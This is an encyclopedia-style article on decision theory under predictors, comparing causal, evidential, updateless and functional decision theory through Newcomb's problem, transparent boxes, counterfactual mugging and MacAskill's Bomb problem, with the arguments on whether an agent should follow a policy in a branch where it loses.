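# Decision policies under predictors in Newcomb-like and extortion problems

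## Newcomb's problem, acts and policies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. Most decision theorists hold that the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. The disagreement matters most in Newcomb-like problems, where a predictor forecasts what the agent will do and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. The predictor may reward only people she expects to pass up a gain. An extortionist who threatens only people he expects to pay is also a predictor. In these problems, the policy that has the best results on average can require an act that is plainly bad in a particular case, and decision theorists dispute whether a rational agent would perform it.

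William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take B alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with a good record forecast this choice. She put the million in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and left B empty if she expected the agent to take both. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes. Decision theorists usually let dollars stand for utility, so that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last.

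| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An act is one option taken at one moment, such as taking both boxes. A branch is one way the problem can unfold, given the predictor's forecast and any chance events. The agent gets $0 or $1,001,000 only in a mispredicted branch, where the forecast was wrong.

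### The evidential and causal verdicts

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that has the highest expected utility conditional on its being chosen. For an act A with possible outcomes o, that quantity is

V(A) = Σ P(o | A) × u(o)

where P(o | A) is the probability of the outcome given the act and u(o) is its utility. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability R, whichever act the agent chooses. The two values are then

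V(one box) = R × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set the accuracy at 99%, which gives one-boxing an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000, so an agent who follows EDT takes one box whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6, but the statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, expects that many people would still take one. At that accuracy, one-boxing has an expected value of $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000.

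Neal also makes explicit that R in the short calculation must be the agent's own probability that the forecast is right, given the act and everything else the agent knows. His example is a published story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that B is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the forecast, and EDT favours taking both boxes.

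Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The philosopher James Joyce, a defender of CDT, gives its formula in a lecture, Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Each K is a "dependency hypothesis", a full description of how the things the agent cares about might depend on its actions. In Newcomb's problem, the two that matter are that B is full and that B is empty. Each has the same probability in the sums for one-boxing and two-boxing, because neither act can affect what is already in the box. Let p be the agent's probability that B is full.

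U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher for every value of p. The calculation does not use the predictor's accuracy, so an agent who follows CDT takes both boxes even against a predictor who is almost never wrong. Such an agent is easy to predict and usually finds B empty. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking two boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

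### Transparent boxes

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In the original problem the agent sees nothing that bears on the forecast, so choosing a policy and choosing an act are the same. The two differ if box B is also transparent, because the agent then sees whether B is full before choosing. In this version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, the predictor fills B if and only if she forecasts that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full.

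Suppose the agent sees the million in box B. Taking both boxes is then certain to yield $1,001,000, and taking only B is certain to yield $1,000,000. CDT still favours taking both. So does EDT, because the agent already knows what B contains and the act can no longer be evidence about it. Neal reports that advocates of both theories widely accept this verdict. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz also accepts it in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he calls two-boxing the rational choice because it guarantees an extra $1,000. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while most who take both leave with $1,000.

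That pattern follows from the policies' expected values under the prior, which is the probability distribution over branches before the agent observes anything in the problem. Two possible observations and two acts give four policies. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, their values are as follows.

| Policy | If B is full | If B is empty | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
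| One box if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 (99%) | $1,000 (1%) | $990,010 |
| One box whatever is in B | $1,000,000 (99%) | $0 (1%) | $990,000 |
| Both boxes whatever is in B | $1,001,000 (1%) | $1,000 (99%) | $11,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | $1,001,000 (1%) | $0 (99%) | $10,010 |

An agent who sees a full box gains $1,000 by taking both, but agents whose policy is to do this see a full box only one time in a hundred. The best of the four policies requires the agent to leave behind $1,000 that it can see, yet is worth about ninety times as much as always taking both.

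Neal points out that if the predictor forecast the agent's actual choice, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking both boxes on seeing B full and one box on seeing B empty. The version that Yudkowsky and Soares use avoids this problem because the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full.

Agents who follow CDT or EDT can do the arithmetic in the table. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, they would bind themselves to take one box if given notice before the forecast, and an agent following EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in B. But once they have seen the million, the same agents take both boxes. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this theory took shape, calls this fault dynamic inconsistency, meaning that the agent would commit in advance to one choice but prefers another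 when the time comes to choose.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, conclude that agents should select policies instead of acts. They argue that policy selection includes act selection as a special case, since an agent who selects policies can always adopt the policy of responding to each observation with whatever act then looks best. That is usually the best policy anyway, but an agent who selects acts after observing cannot always imitate one who selects policies. This shows that policy selection does at least as well as act selection when both are evaluated by the prior. A defender of CDT can accept that and still deny that the prior is the right measure for someone who is looking at a full box.

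### Updateless and functional decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong, evaluates choices by the agent's prior probabilities, even after the agent has made observations. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, that receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and must return an output. For each possible output, the agent considers what would follow in every program that runs S, or anything logically equivalent to S, on X. The physical world counts as one such program, and it includes a predictor's model of the agent. The agent uses X only to specify the input for which it is choosing an output, not to revise the probabilities of the possible worlds.

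Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced a few months earlier. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the agent for $100. On tails, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. If the agent starts with $100 and the prediction is reliable, a policy of paying on heads leaves it with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Under UDT, the agent pays the $100 on heads, even though the coin has already landed and it can no longer win the $10,000.

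In its first form the theory had the agent choose the output for each input separately, and Dai found in 2010 that this could go wrong. LessWrong illustrates the fault with a coin that the agent sees before choosing between $10 and $20, where the agent gets nothing if a simulation of the same agent, shown the other side of the coin, would have chosen differently. An agent who expects the simulation to choose $10 will also choose $10. The repair is to choose the whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as a calculation that the agent can complete before any input arrives:

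EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E is a possible history of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent implements f, and U(E) is the history's utility. The agent finds the policy with the highest total and, on receiving X, performs the act the policy assigns to X. Under this form of UDT, the agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility by the prior, whatever the agent has since observed.

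Functional decision theory (FDT) comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. In CDT the agent imagines her physical act changing and recomputes everything the act causes. In FDT she imagines the answer to a mathematical question changing, namely what her decision function returns for her present beliefs and observation, and recomputes everything that depends on that answer. In symbols, with P for her probabilities, G for a graph of what depends on what, x for her observation and V for the value of the outcome, she takes the act a that maximises

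E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

where "do" means setting that one quantity by hand and leaving alone whatever does not depend on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that the graph has to record subjunctive dependence. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines that sum having a different answer must imagine both displays changing. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the same relation connects an agent with a predictor who has modelled her accurately, though critics contest this. A correlation alone does not count as subjunctive dependence. For example, if both calculators are pink, repainting one would not change the colour of the other.

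With transparent boxes, an agent following FDT takes only B, even though she can see the million in it. She considers what her decision procedure returns for the observation "B is full". If it returns "one box", the predictor very probably foresaw this and filled B, and her expected total is $990,010. If it returns "both boxes", the predictor very probably foresaw that and left B empty, and her expected total is $11,000. These figures match the table of policies because she still counts the case in which B is empty, even though she can see that it is full.

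UDT and FDT differ in how the agent works out the consequences of an output. Dai's approach is closer to EDT: the agent treats the output as evidence and infers what else is likely to be true. FDT is closer to CDT, because the agent changes only what depends on the output according to the graph. Neither method is complete, since Dai leaves the hard step to an unspecified "mathematical intuition", and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to construct the graph from observation. FDT's formula also chooses among acts, whereas revised UDT chooses among policies. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version with policies, but that the choice makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

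In most problems with a predictor, the forecast matches the agent's policy only because the predictor modelled the agent. The two theories agree in these problems because treating the output as evidence about the forecast gives the same probabilities as treating the forecast as dependent on the output. Both theories also have the agent give weight to branches that her observations have already ruled out.

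In the transparent-box problem, following the best policy means giving up $1,000 while collecting a million, which a critic may find odd but not alarming. The loss can be much worse. In the Bomb problem, a rare misprediction leaves the agent in a branch where following the best policy means dying. These cases raise the question of whether an agent should carry out a good policy in a branch where doing so loses. UDT and FDT both rest on the judgement that she should, because the policy's expected utility by the prior still binds her after she learns which branch she is in.

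## The Bomb problem: a loss that follows from a rare misprediction

William MacAskill introduced the Bomb problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) as an objection to FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago forecast her choice by running a simulation of her. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the forecast was Right, and left that box empty if the forecast was Left. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases (10⁻²⁴), and left a note saying that the forecast was Right and that the bomb is therefore in Left.

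The agent is also the only person left in the universe. She has a happy life, but she will never meet anyone again or face another choice that someone has predicted. She therefore has none of the usual reasons to accept a loss on principle, such as protecting her reputation or deterring others from trying the same thing.

| | Forecast was Left (Left is empty) | Forecast was Right (bomb in Left) |
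|---|---|---|
| Agent takes Left | Lives, pays nothing | Burns to death |
| Agent takes Right | Lives, pays $100 | Lives, pays $100 |

The agent can see that she is in the right-hand column. If she takes Left, the predictor has mispredicted her choice. The predictor plants a bomb only for people it expects to pay, much as a ransomware gang might attack only companies it expects to pay.

### The three verdicts

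An agent who follows CDT takes Right. The bomb is already in the Left box and her choice can't move it, so taking Left causes her death and taking Right costs her $100.

An agent who follows EDT also takes Right. As with the transparent boxes, her choice gives her no evidence about contents she can already see. If the boxes were closed and there were no note, the probability of a bomb given that she takes Left would be only 10⁻²⁴, so she would take Left to save the $100.

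An agent who follows FDT takes Left even with the bomb in view. She asks what would happen if her decision procedure returned "Left" in this situation. The simulation ran the same procedure, so it would have returned "Left" too. The predictor would then have put no bomb in that box, and she would save $100.

MacAskill objects that the agent takes Left knowing that she will "slowly burn to death". He finds this much less plausible than the worst recommendations of CDT or EDT. It also violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of every act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

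### The cost of each policy

The case for Left rests on the expected cost of each policy under the prior, before the agent sees either box. Let e be the predictor's error rate and D the loss in dollars if she dies. Assume for now that the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing a bomb, and that she always takes Left when it is empty and therefore free.

Suppose her policy is to take Left even if she sees a bomb there. With probability 1 − e, the predictor foresees this and leaves Left empty, and she pays nothing. With probability e, the predictor wrongly expects her to take Right and plants the bomb, and she dies. Suppose instead that her policy is to take Right if she sees a bomb. With probability 1 − e, the predictor foresees this and plants the bomb, and she pays $100. With probability e, she finds Left empty, takes it, and pays nothing.

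Cost(Left on seeing the bomb) = e × D

Cost(Right on seeing the bomb, Left otherwise) = (1 − e) × $100

The two policies cost the same when D = $100 × (1 − e) / e. The Left policy is cheaper when D is lower, and the Right policy is cheaper when D is higher.

| Error rate | Break-even value of D |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $99,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about $100 million |
| 1 in a trillion trillion | about $10²⁶ |

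D measures how an agent trades small risks of death against money, not the price at which she would agree to die. If she sets D at $10 million, the Left policy is cheaper only when the predictor errs less often than about 1 time in 100,000. With MacAskill's predictor, the Left policy has an expected cost of $10⁻¹⁷, against almost exactly $100 for the Right policy. An agent who would accept no risk of death for any sum has no finite D. She should prefer the Right policy however good the predictor is, but she could also never cross a road to save money.

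Whether FDT favours Left therefore depends on how accurate the predictor is. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a D of $10 million, the Left policy has an expected cost of $10,000 and the Right policy $99.90, so an agent following FDT takes Right, as she would under CDT or EDT. The theories differ on Bomb only because MacAskill's predictor is so accurate.

The predictor's accuracy also affects what the agent can learn from seeing a bomb. The predictor plants one only after forecasting Right, so if she is certain that her policy is to take Left, she can conclude that the forecast was wrong. But few people could be that certain about themselves. Suppose that before looking, she assigns a probability of one in a billion to taking Right if she sees a bomb. The probability of a bomb is nearly 1 if she would take Right and 10⁻²⁴ if she would take Left. Once she sees one, the odds are therefore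 a million billion to one that she is about to take Right.

The agent might also doubt what she knows about the predictor. One commenter on MacAskill's critique argues that an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to have met a one-in-a-trillion-trillion failure, and so should take Right. If D is $10 million, Left stops being the better policy once the agent thinks there is more than about a 1 in 50,000 chance that the predictor merely tossed a coin. Such doubt is a good reason for a real person to take Right, but it does not settle the dispute about the theories, because the problem stipulates that the agent knows the error rate.

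### What the simulation sees

MacAskill says the predictor simulated the agent, but he does not say what the simulated agent saw. A commenter on his critique points out that UDT's verdict depends on this.

Suppose the simulation sees no bomb in Left. The simulated agent then takes Left, as anyone would, and the predictor leaves the real box empty. A real agent who sees a bomb is in the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor made a mistake. Her choice on seeing the bomb did not affect the forecast, because the simulation never saw one. The best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, which costs her $100 with probability e. UDT and CDT agents therefore both take Right when they see a bomb.

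The previous calculation applies only if the simulation sees a bomb. In that case, whether the predictor plants a bomb depends on what the agent would do on seeing one, and a policy of paying $100 brings about the situation in which she has to pay.

| | Simulation sees no bomb | Simulation sees a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast depends on | what she does when Left is empty | what she does when Left holds a bomb |
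| Expected cost of taking Left whatever she sees | e × D | e × D |
| Expected cost of taking Right only on seeing a bomb | e × $100 | (1 − e) × $100 |
| Act under UDT on seeing the bomb | Right | Left, if D is below its break-even value |

The note also complicates the problem, because the predictor can truthfully report the forecast only after the simulation has finished, yet the real agent reads the note before choosing. In the discussion of *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), an online defence of FDT, one commenter points out that the agent might find no note, a note reporting a forecast of Left, or a note reporting a forecast of Right. With two possible acts in each case, she has eight policies to compare instead of two. She could, for example, do the opposite of whatever the note reports, and a predictor who always left a truthful note would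 then always be wrong. An error rate of 10⁻²⁴ is therefore impossible if the predictor leaves truthful notes for every kind of agent. The commenter concludes that MacAskill analysed a problem without notes and applied the result to a problem with one, and that an agent following FDT would take Right under most assumptions about when notes appear.

These objections to the wording are fair, but a small change answers them and leaves the problem for FDT in place. A variant from July 2026, called Bomb*, makes both boxes transparent and drops the note and the simulation. Omega, the usual name on LessWrong for an almost perfect predictor, predicted what the agent would do if she saw a live bomb in Left, and put one there only if it predicted she would take Right. Its failure rate in that exact situation is again 1 in a trillion trillion. Instead of costing $100, Right contains a glitter bomb that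 would take hours to clean up. Judged by the prior, the policy of taking Left is better as long as the agent values avoiding the cleaning more than avoiding a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning to death. An agent with ordinary preferences who follows UDT or FDT therefore takes Left even though she sees the live bomb there, and she dies.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* mainly argues that MacAskill's agent does not have the full knowledge he attributes to her. If the predictor simulates her accurately, the simulated agent sees the same boxes and note as the real one, and neither can tell which she is. When the simulated agent takes Left, nobody burns, the predictor leaves the real Left box empty, and the real agent saves $100.

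The essay supports this with a case it calls Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a fair coin and puts a sleeping person in one of two indistinguishable white rooms, depending on how the coin lands. After she wakes, with no memory of how she got there, Omega offers her a box. It contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. She should take the box, because its expected value is $4,950. Asking whether she should take it if the coin landed tails would be pointless, since she cannot know that it did. On this view, asking what the agent in Bomb should do given that she and the bomb are real is pointless for the same reason.

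The probabilities are more lopsided in Bomb than in Identical Rooms. If the simulation sees a bomb, every run includes one simulated agent who sees one. If the agent's policy is to take Left, the real agent sees a bomb in only one run in a trillion trillion. An agent who sees a bomb, and considers herself equally likely to be any of the agents who see one, should then be almost certain that she is the simulation. If her policy is to take Right, the real agent nearly always sees a bomb too, so she is about as likely to be the real agent as the simulation.

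A commenter on the essay responds with a version of the problem in which the predictor examines the agent's brain and deduces what she will do, without simulating her. An agent following FDT still takes Left, because the prediction still depends on her decision procedure. But she no longer has any particular reason to think she might be a simulation, and the commenter thinks she would clearly do better to take Right. Another participant, who also defends FDT, agrees that the theory does not require reasoning about whether one is in a simulation. If so, the possibility of being simulated cannot be the general reason for taking Left.

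Defenders of the reply could argue that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious person is itself conscious and could therefore wonder whether it is real. A commenter on MacAskill's critique raises this possibility. This assumption would extend the reply to Bomb*, but it is a strong claim about minds, and neither UDT nor FDT depends on it.

The reply also assumes that the agent cares about more than herself. The commenter who asked what the simulation sees imagines an agent who cares only about whichever individual she turns out to be. This agent reasons that if she is the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice will make no difference to her, but if she is real, Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right even if she is almost certainly the simulation. UDT cannot represent her preferences because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without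 singling out one individual as "me", so in effect it requires an agent to care about her copies.

Another participant answered that even this selfish agent would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The original commenter agreed, but replied that the agent had not done so and could still think it rational to take Right. The simulation reply thus works for an agent who cares about the real person's fate, whether or not she is that person, and who has good reason to believe that the predictor simulated her. In Bomb*, she has no good reason to believe that it did.

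### Whether the case is too improbable to matter

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts that an agent who sees the bomb could save her life for $100. But it argues that an agent who would take Left finds the box empty, and lives without paying, in all but one of every trillion trillion cases. The essay quotes Vaniver, a LessWrong user, who compares MacAskill's objection to mocking people for boarding a plane that later crashed, when one should judge them by what they knew as they boarded. Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, compares the agent to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and then complains that the bet was irrational.

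The analogies fit the choice of a policy well, but they fit the choice of a box less well. The passengers did not know about the crash when they boarded, and the gambler did not know how the dice would fall when she bet, but the agent in Bomb chooses after she has seen the bomb. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that it does not matter how rarely anyone gets into her position, because she already knows what each box will do to her. A defender has to show, without relying on rarity alone, why she should still act on odds that applied before she looked.

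Bentham's Bulldog also describes a case in which the loss is not rare. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor simulates each person to predict, with 99.9% accuracy, whether she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit thirty years after waking. The predictor wakes only the people it expects to do so, and waking is very good for them. Let W be the value of waking and C the harm of losing the leg.

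Value(cut off the leg) = 0.999 × (W − C)

Value(keep the leg) = 0.001 × W

The policy of cutting is better whenever W is more than about 1.001 times C. An agent following FDT who wakes up should therefore cut off her leg thirty years later, even though nothing can then undo her waking. This loss normally follows a correct prediction, and nearly everyone with that policy who wakes up has to cut. Defenders of FDT who excuse the loss in Bomb because it almost never happens need a different defence here.

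The loss in Bomb is rare, unlike the loss in the leg case, but it comes with no compensation. The agent who loses her leg has at least received thirty years of life in exchange. Similarly, the agent who leaves $1,000 behind in the transparent-box problem walks away with a million. The agent who dies in Bomb has received nothing, because the benefits of her policy all fall in branches other than hers.

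In the comments on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a supporter of UDT takes the argument from rarity further and denies that the situation in Bomb is real in the usual sense. If the agent's policy is to take Left, then almost everything in MacAskill's description exists only in the predictor's imagination. Her response to seeing a bomb is still well defined, just as a program has a well-defined output for an input it never receives. An opponent replies that if something is happening to him, it is real, and that he cannot see what the thought experiment would be about otherwise. The supporter thinks the two sides are reading different problems. In one, the bomb is certainly there, and in the other, its presence depends on what the agent would do. That explains much of the disagreement, but MacAskill did stipulate the bomb. Even on the supporter's reading, there is a small chance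 that the agent sees a real bomb, and the theory still has her take Left.

### Whether the stakes distort the intuition

People are bad at judging tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes, and another commenter on MacAskill's critique suspects that Bomb exploits this. The commenter imagines a button that pays $100 but has a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning whoever presses it to death. The commenter expects that most people would refuse to press it, even though it has the same payoffs and probabilities as the Left policy and involves no predictor. If so, some of the revulsion at taking Left has nothing to do with FDT.

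The bias could well affect how people judge the policy in advance. It is less clear that it affects how they judge the act, because an agent who sees the bomb has no tiny probability to weigh: she will certainly die if she takes Left. Someone can press the button and still take Right in Bomb without being confused about probability, and CDT and EDT recommend both to anyone for whom D is less than $10²⁶.

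The commenter proposes a fairer test, in which a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb and the predictor may be less accurate. The Left policy is then better whenever the predictor errs in fewer than 1 case in 11. At a 1% error rate, its expected cost is $10, compared with $99 for the policy of taking Right on seeing the fine. Many readers will find it much easier to imagine taking Left here, since they would be sticking to a policy that saves money nearly every time. MacAskill's objection still applies, because his principle does not depend on the size of the loss. An agent who sees the fine in Left and takes that box anyway pays $1,000 when she could have paid $100.

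## Judging a choice by its actual outcome or by the policy behind it

The dispute over Bomb turns on whether Guaranteed Payoffs is true. The argument for taking Right in Bomb has three premises.

1. The agent is certain which state of the world she is in. She knows that there is a bomb in Left.
2. She is certain what each act would bring her in that state. Left would kill her, and Right would cost her $100.
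3. An agent who is certain of both should take the act that gives her the most utility.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill treats premise 3 as a constraint on any plausible decision theory. Expected utility is a tool for choosing under uncertainty, and he thinks an agent with no uncertainty does not need it.

Many Bayesians would question premises 1 and 2, because they hold that nobody should assign a probability of 1 to a fact about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent does assign a probability of 1 to anything in her evidence, and that he could restate the principle for agents who are nearly certain. That version would still count against FDT. For an agent who treats death as a loss of $10 million and updates on what she sees, Left has the higher expected utility only if she thinks it more than 99.999% likely that the box is really empty.

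Defenders who suggest that the agent might be a simulation dispute premise 1. Abram Demski accepts that she knows where the bomb is, but denies premise 3. He points out that the two sides disagree about what maximising utility means. A defender of FDT could equally say that CDT and EDT fail in Bomb, because taking Right does not maximise utility as the agent would have calculated it before she looked. Demski would accept a version of the principle for an agent whose prior leaves nothing uncertain, but the agent's prior in Bomb is uncertain because the problem specifies a failure rate for the predictor.

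### The prior and the construction

Demski's own standard is expected utility by the prior, which is what he means when he says UDT "gets the most utility". He describes FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, left vague partly on purpose. He mostly endorses the claim that FDT does better only where it chooses the same acts as UDT.

MacAskill describes Bomb from the point of view of someone who has already seen the bomb. Demski admits that UDT in a sense changes the problem by scoring that person's choice from an earlier point. He argues that anyone who states a decision problem should also specify how agents get into it, which he calls the "construction". One then scores agents by how well they do over the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction consists of the predictor, her error rate and her rule for planting bombs, and the policy of taking Left does better over all of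 it than the policy of taking Right.

Suppose instead that a vandal puts a bomb in Left for everyone, whichever box they would take. The agent sees the same two boxes, and each act has the same outcome as before, but a policy of taking Left now always kills her, so under UDT she takes Right. Under CDT and EDT the two cases are the same problem, since only the present contents of the boxes matter. Demski accepts that they are radically different problems for FDT.

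Some scenarios cannot happen to agents with certain policies. If the predictor in MacAskill's scenario never erred, an agent whose policy is to take Left would never see a bomb there. Demski counts this in the policy's favour, because the agent has made a bad situation impossible.

He also argues that the verdict can be reached without FDT's unusual counterfactuals. In the statistician Leonard Savage's framework, an agent chooses among acts that assign an outcome to each possible state. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with the probabilities given in the problem, Left has the higher expected utility. But Savage's framework requires that the agent's act not affect which state holds, and a defender of CDT will say that here it does. Once the bomb is in the box, the agent makes the predictor right by taking Right and wrong by taking Left.

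Demski's other comparison is with a game in extensive form, a tree of choices and chance events with a payoff at the end of each path. In a game with one player, the best strategy for the whole tree can include a bad move at a point the player rarely reaches. Game theorists often also require the strategy to be best from every point onward. CDT's verdict in Bomb follows from this requirement, which UDT drops.

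The appeal to constructions explains UDT's verdicts but leaves two difficulties. First, people often face a choice without knowing how they came to face it, and even when they know, they can begin the construction at different points. In the case of the predictor who wakes only people he expects to cut off a leg, the policy of cutting looks good if the construction begins before everyone falls asleep and pointless if it begins after they wake. Second, MacAskill could accept a construction, agree on the score of every policy in it, and still deny that an agent who has seen the bomb should act on that score. Demski calls the point about constructions "possibly a bit subtle (and hastily made)" and suspects that much of the disagreement lies there.

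### Policies that respond to evidence

MacAskill objects that the prior is a bad standard even for ordinary choices. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility by her prior, yet she should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answers that the standard applies to policies, and a policy can assign a different sandwich to each thing she might learn. Suppose she initially thought she was 70% likely to prefer avocado. Suppose also that a sandwich is worth 1 if she prefers it and 0 otherwise.

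| Policy | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|
| Always avocado | 0.7 |
| Always hummus | 0.3 |
| Whichever she turns out to prefer | 1 |

Under the best policy, she eats hummus after finding that she prefers it, so the objection fails against UDT. But MacAskill was attacking a criterion that, as he notes, Yudkowsky and Soares never state in their paper.

It also helps to locate the real disagreement. Let x be an observation and f(x) the act that policy f assigns to it. In ordinary problems, the value of a policy is

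EU(f) = Σ P(x) × E(u | x, f(x))

where P(x) is the prior probability of the observation and the second factor is the expected utility of that act given that observation. Each term in the sum depends on only one of the agent's acts, so she can maximise the total by choosing the best act for each observation separately. This is what an agent does when she updates on her evidence and then chooses. The two methods can differ only if the terms are linked. In Bomb, the probability of seeing a bomb depends on what the agent would do on seeing one. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after one observation depends on what she would do after another.

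### Losses without a misprediction

In counterfactual mugging, Dai's main example for UDT, prediction errors play no part in the dispute if the predictor is never wrong. Compared with refusing, a policy of paying wins $10,000 if the coin lands favorably and costs $100 if it doesn't, an average gain of $4,950.

An agent who has just seen an unlucky toss knows that paying will lose $100 and refusing will lose nothing. Guaranteed Payoffs therefore favours refusing, while UDT favours paying. An agent with a policy of paying loses money half the time, even though every forecast is correct.

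The policy of paying can be worthwhile even if the loss is even more likely. If the agent loses the toss with probability q, the policy's expected value is (1 − q) × $10,000 − q × $100, which is positive for any q below about 0.990. If the agent lost 99 times in 100, the expected gain would be $1, so an agent following UDT would still pay.

Neither standard justifies accepting the loss in Bomb because it is rare while rejecting the loss to the mugger because it is common. Under the prior, a loss is weighed by its size multiplied by its probability. The expected loss is $50 for the mugger's demand and almost nothing in Bomb, but each is acceptable because the policy's benefits outweigh it. Guaranteed Payoffs ignores the probability of the loss, since the agent already knows that it is the outcome she faces.

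How often a policy loses affects what the agent should believe when it does. An agent who planned to take Left and then sees a bomb has good reason to suspect that she misunderstood the predictor or herself, but she learns nothing surprising about the set-up when a fair coin lands badly. Counterfactual mugging is therefore the cleaner test of whether an agent should follow a policy in a branch where it loses. A real person might still doubt that the mugger would have paid her, but that doubt does not depend on how the coin landed.

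Repetition also makes common losses easier to accept. Over 20 independent tosses, the policy of paying gains $99,000 on average, and the agent ends up behind only if she loses all 20, a chance of about one in a million. With one toss, half of the agents who follow this policy end up poorer, and an agent who burns to death in Bomb has no later rounds in which to recover. But repetition does not remove the conflict at any single toss. If the predictor's later forecasts do not depend on whether the agent pays this time, then under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep the $100 on every unlucky toss.

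In counterfactual mugging, paying after an unlucky toss benefits nobody who exists, because the person who would have received the $10,000 is not real. A reply to Bentham's Bulldog's essay on LessWrong describes a similar conflict with a real beneficiary. Someone is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one scoop of ice cream for himself and two scoops for the other copy. A selfish person who follows CDT wants the two scoops chosen as long as he does not know which copy he will be. Once he knows that he is the one choosing, he takes the single scoop. His earlier and later judgements therefore conflict even without a predictor or an unrealised branch. An agent who cared equally about both copies would avoid this conflict, but not the one in counterfactual mugging.

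### Whether FDT agents get more utility

Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on the claim that agents who follow FDT get more utility. MacAskill collects the passages where they make this claim and finds that they compare agents' utility in several ways, which favour different theories. Some passages concern how agents fare over their lives, while others concern the average result of facing one problem repeatedly, or results in possible worlds other than the agent's own.

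| Measure | What it compares | Theory it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Utility within a given problem | Agents facing the same boxes or the same threat | CDT, and also EDT if the contents are visible |
| Population average | Everyone who enters the problem | FDT with transparent boxes; disputed in other cases |
| Lifetime utility | Whole lives in a particular world | Depends on the world |
| Prior expected utility | Policies, scored over the construction | UDT, and FDT where the two agree |

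In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz first compares utility within a given problem. Among people who see a million dollars in the transparent box, those who follow CDT leave with $1,000 more than those who follow FDT. He thinks the best test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test, though he says he cannot prove it is the right one.

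A commenter on Schwarz's essay objects that a CDT agent facing a perfect predictor can never see a full box, and that Schwarz therefore credits her with winnings she could not have had. Schwarz replies that his predictors are fallible, so a CDT agent can see a full box. With the 99% predictor, though, only one CDT agent in a hundred sees the million.

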